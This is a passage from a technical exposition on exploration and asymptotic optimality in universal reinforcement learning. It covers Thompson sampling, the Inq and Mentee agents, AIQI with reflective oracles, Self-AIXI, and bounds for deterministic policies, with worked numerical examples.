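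This condition is hard to meet under geometric discounting. In $\nu$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that has played only up can achieve a value of 0.81 once the reward is available, while one that has already unlocked the reward can achieve 1. The difference of 0.19 never shrinks, so $\nu$ is not recoverable, even though the agent loses only two steps of reward. If we keep the three-down lock but use the subgeometric weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, those two steps carry about 1% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.1% at step one million, because the horizon grows and a fixed delay takes up less of it.

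In recoverable environments, every policy that is optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than time. This theorem requires the discount weights to be positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time.

The proof first compares the policy with any rival at a late step. By recoverability, the best values available to the two are nearly equal on average, and by optimality in mean the policy comes close to achieving its own. So from some step $t_0$ onwards, no rival's expected discounted reward exceeds the policy's by more than $\varepsilon$. A lemma then turns this statement about discounted rewards into a bound on undiscounted regret up to step $m$:

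$$R_m \;\le\; \varepsilon m + (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \varepsilon + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(1-\varepsilon).$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the last term is only about 27. When we divide by $m$ and let $m$ grow, everything but $\varepsilon$ disappears, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. The last term explains the condition on the horizon, since an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life on a single exploration. The theorem gives no bound on $t_0$, so it gives no rate for regret either. Its converse is false, because a policy that pulls a bad lever only at time steps that are powers of two has very low regret without being optimal in mean.

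In an environment that is not recoverable, even the optimal discounted policy can have regret that grows linearly with time. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ must choose once between a reward of 1/2 forever and a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by nothing. The optimal policy takes the second option, because its normalised discounted value is 0.65 and that of the first is 0.5. From the eleventh step onwards, it then earns 1/2 less per step than it would have with the first option.

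### The price of looking for the best lever

An agent with sublinear regret can still give up a lot of reward for a small improvement. Leike and colleagues describe a family of $n$ bandits, each with $n+1$ levers. The first lever gives $1-\varepsilon$ in every bandit. In bandit $i$, lever $i+1$ gives 1 and the remaining levers give 0. If the bandits are equally likely and $\varepsilon$ is less than $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, about 0.09 for $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it is not the best lever in any bandit. The agent instead tries the others in random order until it finds the one that gives 1, trying about $n/2$ of them on average.

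With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 50 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps, while Thompson sampling loses about 500 if it pulls each wrong lever only once. If it pulls each wrong lever for a 22-step block, as the 2016 policy requires, it loses about 11,000 before it finds the right one. After that it loses nothing more, while the Bayes-optimal agent goes on losing 0.05 per step. Thompson sampling has the higher total reward after about 10,000 steps with single pulls, or about 220,000 with 22-step blocks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards that far away have practically no weight at the start.

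The choice of prior can make Thompson sampling behave more like a Bayes-optimal agent. Some classes slightly larger than the computable environments contain the Bayesian mixture $\xi$, and the designer can give it a prior probability of, say, 99%. This probability never changes, so in 99% of its draws the agent acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would. It is still optimal in mean, because the remaining draws supply the exploration that a Bayes-optimal agent lacks.

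Thompson sampling takes only actions that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible, so it avoids the waste that Sunehag and Hutter objected to, of studying levers already known to be inferior. But an inferior action can be the best source of information. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári found a bandit problem in which the most efficient way to explore includes actions that the agent already knows are suboptimal. Leike and colleagues regard the failure to take such actions as a fundamental flaw of both Thompson sampling and optimism. If each of the 1,000 bandits had one more lever, which gave no reward but displayed the number of the best lever, pulling it once would yield about 10 bits of information and end the search. Thompson sampling would never pull it, because the optimal policy in each bandit goes straight to the best lever.

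## Inq, a randomised policy that is strongly optimal

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, explores where it expects to learn most, as BayesExp does, but Inq decides again at every step whether to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, provided its horizon is bounded.

Inq is a Bayesian agent. It gives each computable environment $\nu$ a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. The small positive $\varepsilon$ makes the prior fall slightly faster than the usual $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which gives it finite entropy. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to tell the agent which environment it is in, so it limits how much the agent can expect to learn over its lifetime. Any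 other prior with finite entropy would work if it gives the true environment positive probability. When Inq is not exploring, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

### Expeditions

An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. The plan may depend on what the agent sees along the way. Its expected gain from step $t$ is

$$G_m(t) = \max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}^{\alpha}_{\xi}\left[\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t+m}) \log \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t+m})}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})} \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right],$$

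where $\alpha$ ranges over all $m$-step plans and $\xi$ is the agent's mixture of environments. The sum measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved by the end of the plan. Its expectation equals the belief-weighted KL divergence that BayesExp uses.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, studied an agent that pursues only information gain and ignores reward. They showed that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it does not treat noise as information. Inq behaves like this agent some of the time, and less often as it learns.

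Suppose an agent in the up/down environments, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the prior used for BayesExp and Thompson sampling, last tested a full block of downs at step 1,000 and has played up ever since. At step 10,000 the three-step expedition is to play down three times. This would show whether the reward became available at any step from 1,001 to 10,000. The agent assigns that a probability of about 0.09%, so the expected information gain is about 0.01 bits. One-step and two-step expeditions have no expected gain, because one or two downs after an up earn nothing in any of these environments.

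### How likely Inq is to follow each one

At every step Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, and for each length it considers the one that begins now and those that began up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the action prescribed by the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability

$$\rho_{m,k}(t) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, G_m(t-k)\right\}.$$

The designer chooses the constant $\eta$, which sets how inquisitive the agent is. With the probability that remains, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

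The first term in the minimum is a cap, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. For each $m$ there are at most $m$ expeditions to choose from, with $k$ running from 0 to $m-1$. The total exploration probability is therefore at most

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{m}{m^2(m+1)} = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{m(m+1)} = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac1m-\frac1{m+1}\right) = 1,$$

since each term cancels part of the next. The cap also makes long expeditions much rarer than short ones:

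| Length $m$ | Cap for one expedition | Cap for all expeditions of this length | Guaranteed chance of completing one that is at its cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 22 | 1/11,132 | 1/506 | about $10^{-89}$ |

The last column follows from Inq having to choose the same expedition $m$ separate times. The true chance can be much higher, because other expeditions or the Bayes-optimal action may result in the same moves.

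Inq's list includes expeditions it has already begun, so that it has some chance of finishing them. For example, the most informative two-step plan might always be to wait one step and then open a box, because the contents become more informative with time. An agent that could only take the first step of a new two-step plan would wait every time, like the agent in Hutter's example that puts off its reward for ever. Inq can also take the second step of the plan it made one step earlier, and so open the box. Cohen and colleagues need this for their proof because they can't use a plan that the agent has no chance of completing to bound the errors in its beliefs.

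An expedition keeps the probability it had when it began, whatever the agent has learned since. It also stays on the list if the agent ignored its first few steps. Its remaining instructions are then arbitrary, because instructions for situations the plan would never reach don't affect its expected gain. Some of Inq's exploratory actions may therefore be of little use.

### Why exploration dies out

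The first half of the proof shows that the agent would run out of things to learn if it kept exploring at a fixed rate. Fix a length $m$ and write $\rho_t$ for $\rho_{m,0}(t)$, the probability of taking the first step of an expedition that begins at step $t$. The agent completes this expedition with probability at least $\rho_t^m$, and its expected information gain if it does is $G_m(t)$. Expected information gain is never negative, so the agent's expected gain over these $m$ steps is at least $\rho_t^m\, G_m(t)$. Because $\rho_t \le \eta\, G_m(t)$, this is at least $\rho_t^{m+1}/\eta$.

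Now add up the gains from expeditions that begin $m$ steps apart and so do not overlap. Their total can't exceed the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Every step belongs to one of $m$ such series, so by the agent's own beliefs the expected sum of all the $\rho_t^{m+1}$ is at most $m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The true environment $\mu$ makes up a share $w(\mu)$ of those beliefs, which means that an expectation in $\mu$ can be at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large:

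$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} \;<\; \infty .$$

If $\rho_t$ rose above some fixed positive number infinitely often, the sum would be infinite. So $\rho_t$ goes to zero with probability 1.

The bound is enough to prove the limit but is nearly useless for estimating how fast it is reached. In the up/down example, the prior has an entropy of about 2.5 bits and $\mu$ has prior weight 1/2. With $\eta = 1$ and $m = 3$, the right-hand side is about 15, which would allow the probability of the three-step expedition to stay at its cap of 1/36 for 25 million steps. For the 22-step expedition, the same calculation allows about $10^{95}$ steps.

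The total exploration probability goes to zero because of the caps. Without them, it might stay positive even though each part goes to zero, since there are infinitely many lengths. The caps ensure that expeditions of $M$ or more steps contribute at most $1/M$ in total. To get the total below 1%, we can take $M = 200$, which leaves at most 0.5% for the long expeditions. The shorter ones account for 19,900 pairs of $m$ and $k$, each with a probability that goes to zero, so their sum eventually drops below 0.5%.

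### Why the agent then acts well

The second half of the proof shows that Inq, unlike AIXI, does not stop exploring too early. For a given length $m$ the cap is constant, so $\rho_t$ can go to zero only if the expected gain $G_m(t)$ does. No $m$-step plan has a higher expected gain than the expedition, so the expected gain of every $m$-step plan also goes to zero, including plans the agent never follows.

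When there is nothing left to learn from a plan, the agent already predicts its results correctly, because the true environment contributes one of the belief-weighted KL divergences that make up the expected gain. If $\mu^{\alpha}$ and $\xi^{\alpha}$ stand for the probabilities that $\mu$ and the agent's mixture give to the next $m$ steps under plan $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{\alpha} \,\|\, \xi^{\alpha}) \;\le\; \frac{G_m(t)}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})} .$$

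As in the proof for Thompson sampling, the agent's belief in the true environment stays above some positive number with probability 1. The right-hand side therefore goes to zero for all $m$-step plans at once. For example, if the belief in $\mu$ never falls below 0.1 and the best $m$-step expedition has an expected gain of 0.00001, measured with natural logarithms, then the probability the agent assigns to any sequence of $m$ outcomes is within 0.01 of its true probability.

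Inq gets this accuracy for every plan of a fixed length, not just for the policy it follows, because it keeps a positive probability of carrying out each informative expedition until it can learn nothing more from that expedition.

The bounded horizon turns accurate predictions into good behaviour. For any $\varepsilon$ there is a fixed $m$ such that the next $m$ steps carry all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight, at every step $t$. Let $\pi^*_\mu$ be the optimal policy in the true environment and $\pi^*_\xi$ the Bayes-optimal one. Once the agent's $m$-step predictions are good enough,

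$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\xi} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\xi} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\mu} + 4\varepsilon .$$

Each outer inequality allows one $\varepsilon$ for prediction errors and one for rewards beyond the next $m$ steps. The middle one holds because $\pi^*_\xi$ is the best policy under the agent's own beliefs. Inq departs from $\pi^*_\xi$ only when it explores, and the chance that it explores at all within the next $m$ steps goes to zero. Inq's gap is therefore at most $4\varepsilon$ plus that chance. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ we need $m = 44$. If the chance of exploring is at most 0.0001 at each of the next 44 steps, the gap is below 0.045. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the gap goes to zero with probability 1.

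The proof depends on the horizon being bounded, because it shows only that predictions become accurate for each fixed length $m$. If the horizon kept growing, the required $m$ would grow too, and Inq's predictions might never become accurate over that length.

### Inq in the up/down environments

At step 10,000, an agent exploring at rate $1/t$ has a chance of about one in $10^{12}$ of playing three downs in a row, regardless of whether anything is left to discover. Inq's chance depends on what it has not yet tested. We can calculate it for the situation above, where the agent is in $\mu$ and made its last test at step 1,000, with $\eta = 1$ and information measured in bits.

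At step 10,000, every new expedition of three or more steps begins with a down. The three-step and four-step expeditions each have a probability of about 0.010, equal to their expected gain. The longer ones are all at their caps, which add up to 0.021, so Inq plays down with a probability of at least 4%. If it does, the expeditions it has just begun all continue with another down. The new ones also begin with a down, and they now include a two-step expedition because two more downs would complete the test. The chance of a second down is therefore at least 9%. After two downs, even a one-step expedition is informative, and the chance of a third down is nearly 16%.

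Multiplied together, these give at least a 0.06% chance that a test starts at any given step, and Inq completes one within 2,000 steps on average. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and draws afresh at every step would need about a billion steps. Inq never commits to the block, but it is about four times as likely to finish a nearly complete test as to begin a new one.

If the agent is in $\mu$, the test brings no reward and rules out every version of $\nu$ that has already started. Going down three more times straight afterwards would have an expected gain of less than a millionth of a bit. New short expeditions therefore have almost no chance of starting, although the old long ones take some time to drop off the list. Untested versions of $\nu$ then slowly accumulate again. While the agent waits, the expected gain from a test rises towards a fixed level and stays there, so the agent tests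 again with probability 1. If the agent is in $\nu$, one of these tests earns the reward and down becomes the Bayes-optimal action. All the environments that the agent still considers possible then make the same predictions, so every new expedition has probability zero.

Inq explores a great deal. Counting the expeditions it has ignored, its total exploration probability at step 10,000 is about 27%, all to gain a hundredth of a bit. If all of those actions were downs, its gap in $\mu$ would be roughly 0.14, about as large as a deterministic policy's gap at the start of a full block. The total also falls slowly, because a long expedition stays at its cap until there is almost nothing to gain from it. If expeditions of all lengths had the same expected gain, the total would shrink roughly in proportion to the cube root of that gain, and would reach 1% only when the gain fell to about 0.0000003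 bits. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the amount of exploration but also delays the tests.

Inq also copes with the light that comes on at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that playing down once while the light is on would now unlock the reward. The two-step expedition of playing down while the light is on, then down again to see whether it worked, has an expected information gain of 0.08 bits. This expedition and the longer ones that begin the same way give Inq at least a 14% chance of exploring whenever the light comes on, however long ago it last did.

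While it is dark, the agent can discover something only on expeditions long enough to reach the next lighting, and the caps on these expeditions keep them rare. If the gaps between lightings grow, the agent spends less and less of its time on such expeditions.

### The grid-world experiments

Nobody can run Inq on the class of all computable environments, because neither the prior nor the mixture is computable there. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on a small class, using the software from *AIXIjs*. The agent searches a square grid for a single dispenser, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on its tile. In the general set-up, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the agent can step in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. A dispenser looks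 like an empty tile, so the agent has to stand on it, perhaps more than once, to find out which it is.

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with Thompson sampling and BayesExp on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 tiles, averaging over 50 simulations. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\eta$ to 1, having found that values of $\eta$ up to 1 worked well. Exact planning was infeasible, so at each decision the agents estimated the best plan from 600 simulated futures and looked only six steps ahead, which limited Inq's expeditions to six steps.

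All three agents did about equally well on the smaller grid. On the larger one, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well and better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the short planning horizon. When Thompson sampling draws a grid whose dispenser is more than six steps away, no plan within its horizon leads to a reward, so the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tile.

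Earlier experiments with the same software support this explanation. Aslanides and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did worse than an approximation of AIXI on a 10 × 10 grid, partly because of the planner. The difference narrowed when they let both agents look ten steps ahead and gave them the same computing time for each action, since Thompson sampling plans with one environment at a time and so gets more planning done in that time. The poor result on the large grid is thus at least partly due to approximate planning, and it doesn't show how Thompson sampling would do with an exact planner.

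These experiments are very weak evidence for the theorem. The theorem concerns the limit of an infinite life, while the commands published with the web demo, *Roger the robot :)*, set each simulation to 200 steps. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans over its whole horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first six steps carry only about 6% of the discount weight, and it takes 230 steps to cover 90%.

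The grids would not separate the two standards even in longer runs. Unlike BayesExp, Inq keeps its gap closed in environments like $\mu$, where there is always another version of $\nu$ to test. In a grid with one fixed dispenser, the agent soon runs out of such possibilities. Cohen and colleagues point out that in Markov decision processes much simpler methods, including Thompson sampling, are enough for asymptotic optimality. The approximate planner also makes the comparison less clear, because it makes every agent behave very randomly, even when the exact policy would be deterministic. The experiments do show that an agent can estimate information gain for short plans in a small class, and that exploring this way works about as well there as BayesExp does.

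### Later work on the theorem

Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the theorem and the experiments without correction. Its abstract calls Thompson sampling asymptotically optimal in mean, though the chapter on Inq still lists it among the weakly optimal agents. Like the 2019 paper, the thesis suggests that further work could extend the exploration rule to continuous classes of environments, for example with a Bayesian neural network as the model, and settle what happens when the agent's horizon grows.

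The proof has turned out to be useful for other agents. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues adapted it to an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. Mentee's expeditions consist of following the mentor for $m$ steps, and the information it gains concerns the mentor's policy as well as the environment. They also changed the rule, to

$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(t-k)\right\},$$

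where $G_m$ now stands for the expected gain from $m$ steps with the mentor. Under this rule the probability begins to fall as soon as the expected gain per step drops below $1/\eta$. For a three-step expedition with an expected gain of 0.01 bits and $\eta = 1$, it is about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 under Inq's rule.

Most of the argument carries over because it depends little on the exact formula. The probability of each expedition must be at most a constant times its expected gain, so that the agent can't keep exploring without learning. It must go to zero only if the expected gain does, so that the agent doesn't stop exploring too soon. The caps must also have a finite sum, so that long expeditions can't keep the total probability of exploring high. Mentee's guarantee is weaker than Inq's because Mentee learns only about the plans its mentor would follow. In the limit, its value at least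 matches the mentor's, again for a bounded horizon.

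## Nearly optimal play with a constant rate of exploration

Inq has to estimate how much it can still learn, because the strong standard requires exploration to fade away without stopping too soon. A designer who accepts a small fixed gap can use a much simpler rule and have the agent take a random action with the same small probability at every step. Kim and Lee prove that an agent of this kind, called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value and stays there. Their standard, strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, requires that in every environment of the class, with probability 1,

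$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr] \le \varepsilon .$$

### Predicting returns instead of the environment

Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling are all model-based, meaning they form beliefs about the environment and use those beliefs to plan. Many practical algorithms are model-free and learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action. AIQI is the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

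At each step, AIQI predicts a return for every available action without simulating the future. The return is the discounted reward it would collect over the next $H$ steps if it took that action and then followed its own policy, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and with probability $\tau$ it picks at random from all the actions.

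AIQI learns to predict returns from its own past, but each return becomes known only after a delay. If $H = 66$, the return from step 9,990 is not complete until step 10,055. The agent therefore writes returns into its history only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N = 104$, the prediction at step 10,000 uses the returns from steps 9,896, 9,792 and so on, which are all complete by then. The agent keeps $N$ predictors, one for each position in the $N$-step cycle, and each is a Bayesian mixture over a class of predictors.

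### Settings for a given gap

Theorem 4.6 guarantees a final gap of at most $\varepsilon$ under these conditions:

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \gamma^{H} \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad N \ge H + \log_{\gamma}\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ they give the following settings. The last two columns apply to the up/down environments, assuming the agent plays down only by accident until it finds the reward.

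| $\varepsilon$ | Largest $\tau$ | Return levels $M$ | Horizon $H$ | Period $N$ | Permanent gap in $\mu$ | Average wait for three downs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 66 | 104 | 0.00025 | 8 billion steps |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 88 | 147 | 0.000025 | 8 trillion steps |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 110 | 191 | 0.0000025 | 8 quadrillion steps |

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof allows an error of 0.02 from each of five sources: random actions, rounding, rewards after the 66th step, wrong predictions, and anything beyond the proof's 39-step lookahead. $N$ is larger than $H$ because of this lookahead. With the extra 38 steps, we can follow an imagined future without reaching a point where the agent would have to insert a return it does not yet know.

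These settings are very cautious for $\mu$ and $\nu$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the gap in $\mu$ would be only 0.025, and the agent would play three downs in a row after about 8,400 steps on average. But the theorem also has to cover environments where a single wrong action, out of two available, forfeits all later reward. There, $\tau = 0.1$ would lower the value by 0.34, while $\tau = 0.001$ would lower it by 0.005.

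### Why a constant rate is enough

As in the proof for Thompson sampling, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent learns to predict the results of its own policy. AIQI also needs accurate predictions about actions it hardly ever takes, and the constant rate provides them. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the agent takes each of them with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$ after every history. It therefore carries out any given sequence of $k$ actions with probability at least

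$$\left(\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^{k}.$$

A large error for one such sequence would mean an error of at least a fixed size for the agent's policy as a whole. The error for the whole policy goes to zero, so the error for every sequence up to the length the proof needs does too. The bound gives no useful estimate of how fast this happens. For 39 steps, two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, the probability above is about $10^{-129}$, and the error in the agent's overall predictions has to fall below that before the proof guarantees a gap of 0.1.

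Once its predictions are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. This lets it find plans of several steps by learning the last step first and working backwards. Suppose up gives 0.2, and down gives 1 on every third down in a row and otherwise nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always playing down is worth about 0.30, but an agent that normally plays up has no reason to start. Eventually it plays down twice in a row while exploring, and learns that a third down is then worth 0.28, while up is worth only 0.2. Once it has adopted the third down, a second down is worth 0.25, and after it adopts that too, a first down is worth 0.23. Down is better than up at each stage, so the agent comes to play down all the time.

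The proof turns this into an inequality, in which the current gap is at most $\gamma$ times the expected gap after one suitably chosen action, plus what the agent loses by not taking the best next action. Applying the inequality 39 times shrinks the unknown remainder to $0.9^{39}$, about 0.016. The other terms are one-step losses, which the proof has already bounded.

The same constant rate rules out full optimality. In $\mu$ the agent always plays down with probability $\tau/2$, so the gap never falls below $\tau/4$. Letting $\tau$ fall to zero would remove this loss, but it would also reduce the chance of each action sequence. The proof would then need the prediction errors to shrink faster than those chances, and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins doesn't bound how fast the errors shrink. Any schedule for $\tau$ that depends only on time also fails in some environment with a light that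 comes on ever more rarely.

Because AIQI learns the value of actions under the policy that produced its history, it can choose badly when that policy is not its own. Kim and Lee illustrate this with a two-step choice. Starting with action 1 leads to a reward of 0.1 whatever comes next, while starting with action 0 leads to a reward of 1 if the agent then takes action 1, and no reward otherwise. Suppose another agent produced the history and followed action 0 with action 1 only 5% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 0 is worth 0.05, so it starts with action 1. An agent that plans with a model of the environment would see that it can follow action 0 with action 1 itself. This doesn't affect Theorem 4.6, which concerns only histories that AIQI produces.

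### A predictor that has to allow for itself

The theorem also assumes that each class of possible predictors contains the true one, meaning the actual probabilities of AIQI's returns in its environment. Game theorists call this assumption a grain of truth. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixture of predictors, which depends on the class. Inq avoids this circularity because its class only has to contain the environment, and the environment's rule does not depend on how Inq chooses its actions.

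AIQI's policy uses a mixture over a class of predictors. A mixture over all computable predictors is not itself computable, so the class of all computable predictors is not an obvious solution. Kim and Lee instead use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Given a program, a possible output and a number $p$, the oracle says whether the program's chance of giving that output is above or below $p$. If the chance is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

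*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains why the random answers are necessary. A program can query the oracle about which of the program's two possible outputs is more likely, and then give the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by a fair coin toss, the program gives each output with probability 1/2, so the random answer is consistent with the program's behaviour.

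We can now let the class contain every predictor that a program with access to the oracle can compute to any desired accuracy. This access is also enough to compute AIQI's policy, so in any computable environment the true probabilities of its returns belong to the class. When two actions have exactly equal expected returns, AIQI must be free to choose between them at random, for the same reason that the oracle must be free to randomise. No computer can implement such an oracle exactly, but one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can print guesses that eventually settle on the correct answers, although no one can tell in general when they have settled.

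### The same repair for Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues had earlier defined an agent called Self-AIXI, which models both the environment and its own policy but does not plan. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming it will afterwards behave as its model of its own policy predicts. They proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but they gave no example of such a class. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", limits how badly the agent may misjudge the actions it does not take.

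In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the second assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". In Wyeth's example, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but it could also choose to sink once in the water. The best plan is to jump in and swim. If the agent is unsure that it would swim, it may never jump, and so never find out. The second assumption in effect gives the agent the knowledge that it would swim.

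Random actions at a constant rate supply that knowledge. The agent occasionally jumps at random, then swims because that is clearly the better action, and so learns to predict that it will swim. Kim and Lee add this rule to Self-AIXI and reuse their proof almost unchanged. There is no rounding or cut-off at $H$ steps, so the only error left in the limit comes from the random actions. The final gap is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.001$.

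The repaired agent also reaches a better target, set by the optimal policy in the true environment rather than by AIXI. Matching AIXI doesn't guarantee good play, because AIXI can stop exploring too early. The new result still requires the agent's class to contain its own policy. Reflective oracles provide such a class, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a second way to obtain one, using a related construction called the reflective universal inductor.

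### Experiments with a computable version

Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that runs on an ordinary computer. It predicts returns with context tree weighting, a fast method that averages over many hypotheses about how much of the recent past matters. They compared this version with an approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to model the environment and plans by simulating possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card form of poker, and finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each.

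AIQI earned more reward for a given amount of computing time in all three tasks, because it spends far less time on each decision. It ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for 10,000. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulated futures on the grid to keep the running time manageable. They note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation.

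The comparison therefore concerns efficiency on small tasks and does not test Theorem 4.6. The agent used 9 or 13 return levels, horizons of 2 to 12 steps, and $N = H$. Its rate of random exploration fell from 99.9% to a minimum of 1% over about 46,000 steps, rather than staying constant.

### The gap that deterministic policies cannot beat

Kim and Lee cite the 2011 theorem as showing that no deterministic policy can match AIQI's guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. As written, Lattimore and Hutter's proof establishes this only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/8. It derives a gap of at least 1/4 in $\nu$ for a policy that stops testing, but only 1/8 in $\mu$ for a policy that keeps testing.

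Their two environments allow such a policy when $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy that tests down at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on meets the standard for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in all of them, because its only lasting loss is the gap of about 0.14 in $\mu$ at each test. Changing the length of the block and the reward for up raises the bound only to about 0.19.

A different pair of environments closes the gap. Neither paper contains this pair, but the derivation is short. In the first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2, and down starts a penalty that lasts $L$ steps, including the step on which the agent chooses down. During the penalty every reward is 0, and the agent's actions can't shorten or extend it. The second environment is the same until some step $T$. From then on there are no penalties, up gives 1/2, and down gives 1.

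Suppose a deterministic policy keeps playing down for ever in the first environment. It must then start infinitely many penalties. Just before each of them the optimal value is 1/2, and the policy is about to earn nothing for $L$ steps, so the gap is at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\gamma^{L}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 7$ this is about 0.26. If the policy plays down only finitely often, we can choose $T$ to be later than both its last down and the end of the last penalty. In the second environment the policy then receives the same rewards as in the first, never plays down again, and earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1. Its gap is 0.5 at every step from $T$ onwards.

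No deterministic policy can therefore bring its final gap below 0.26 in all computable environments, which confirms Kim and Lee's figure for $\gamma = 0.9$. Longer penalties raise this bound to 0.45 for $L = 22$ and 0.495 for $L = 44$, and for any geometric discounting a large enough $L$ rules out every $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. This construction can't go beyond 1/2. If up gave some other reward $u$, exploring would reduce the value by at most $u$ and never exploring would reduce it by $1-u$, and one of these is always 1/2 or less. This doesn't show whether some deterministic policy can keep its gap down to 1/2 in every computable environment.

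An agent that normally plays up but takes a random action with probability 0.001 does far better. In the first environment, its gap is about 0.0013 for $L = 7$ and 0.0025 for $L = 44$. In the second, the first time it plays down and is rewarded comes about 2,000 steps after $T$ on average.

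## The case against exploring for ever

AIQI's random actions never become rarer, and Inq's become rarer but never end. Both agents keep testing options that have failed thousands of times, because in some computable environment the next test would succeed. A Bayes-optimal agent tests an option only while it expects the test to increase its total reward. Its defenders can argue that testing beyond that point wastes reward and is dangerous.

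### Exploring only while it pays

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It values information only for the reward it expects the information to bring, so it experiments only when no other plan has a higher expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* says AIXI settles the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "implicitly", and "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. No other policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, so forcing AIXI to explore more can lower that expected reward but cannot raise it.

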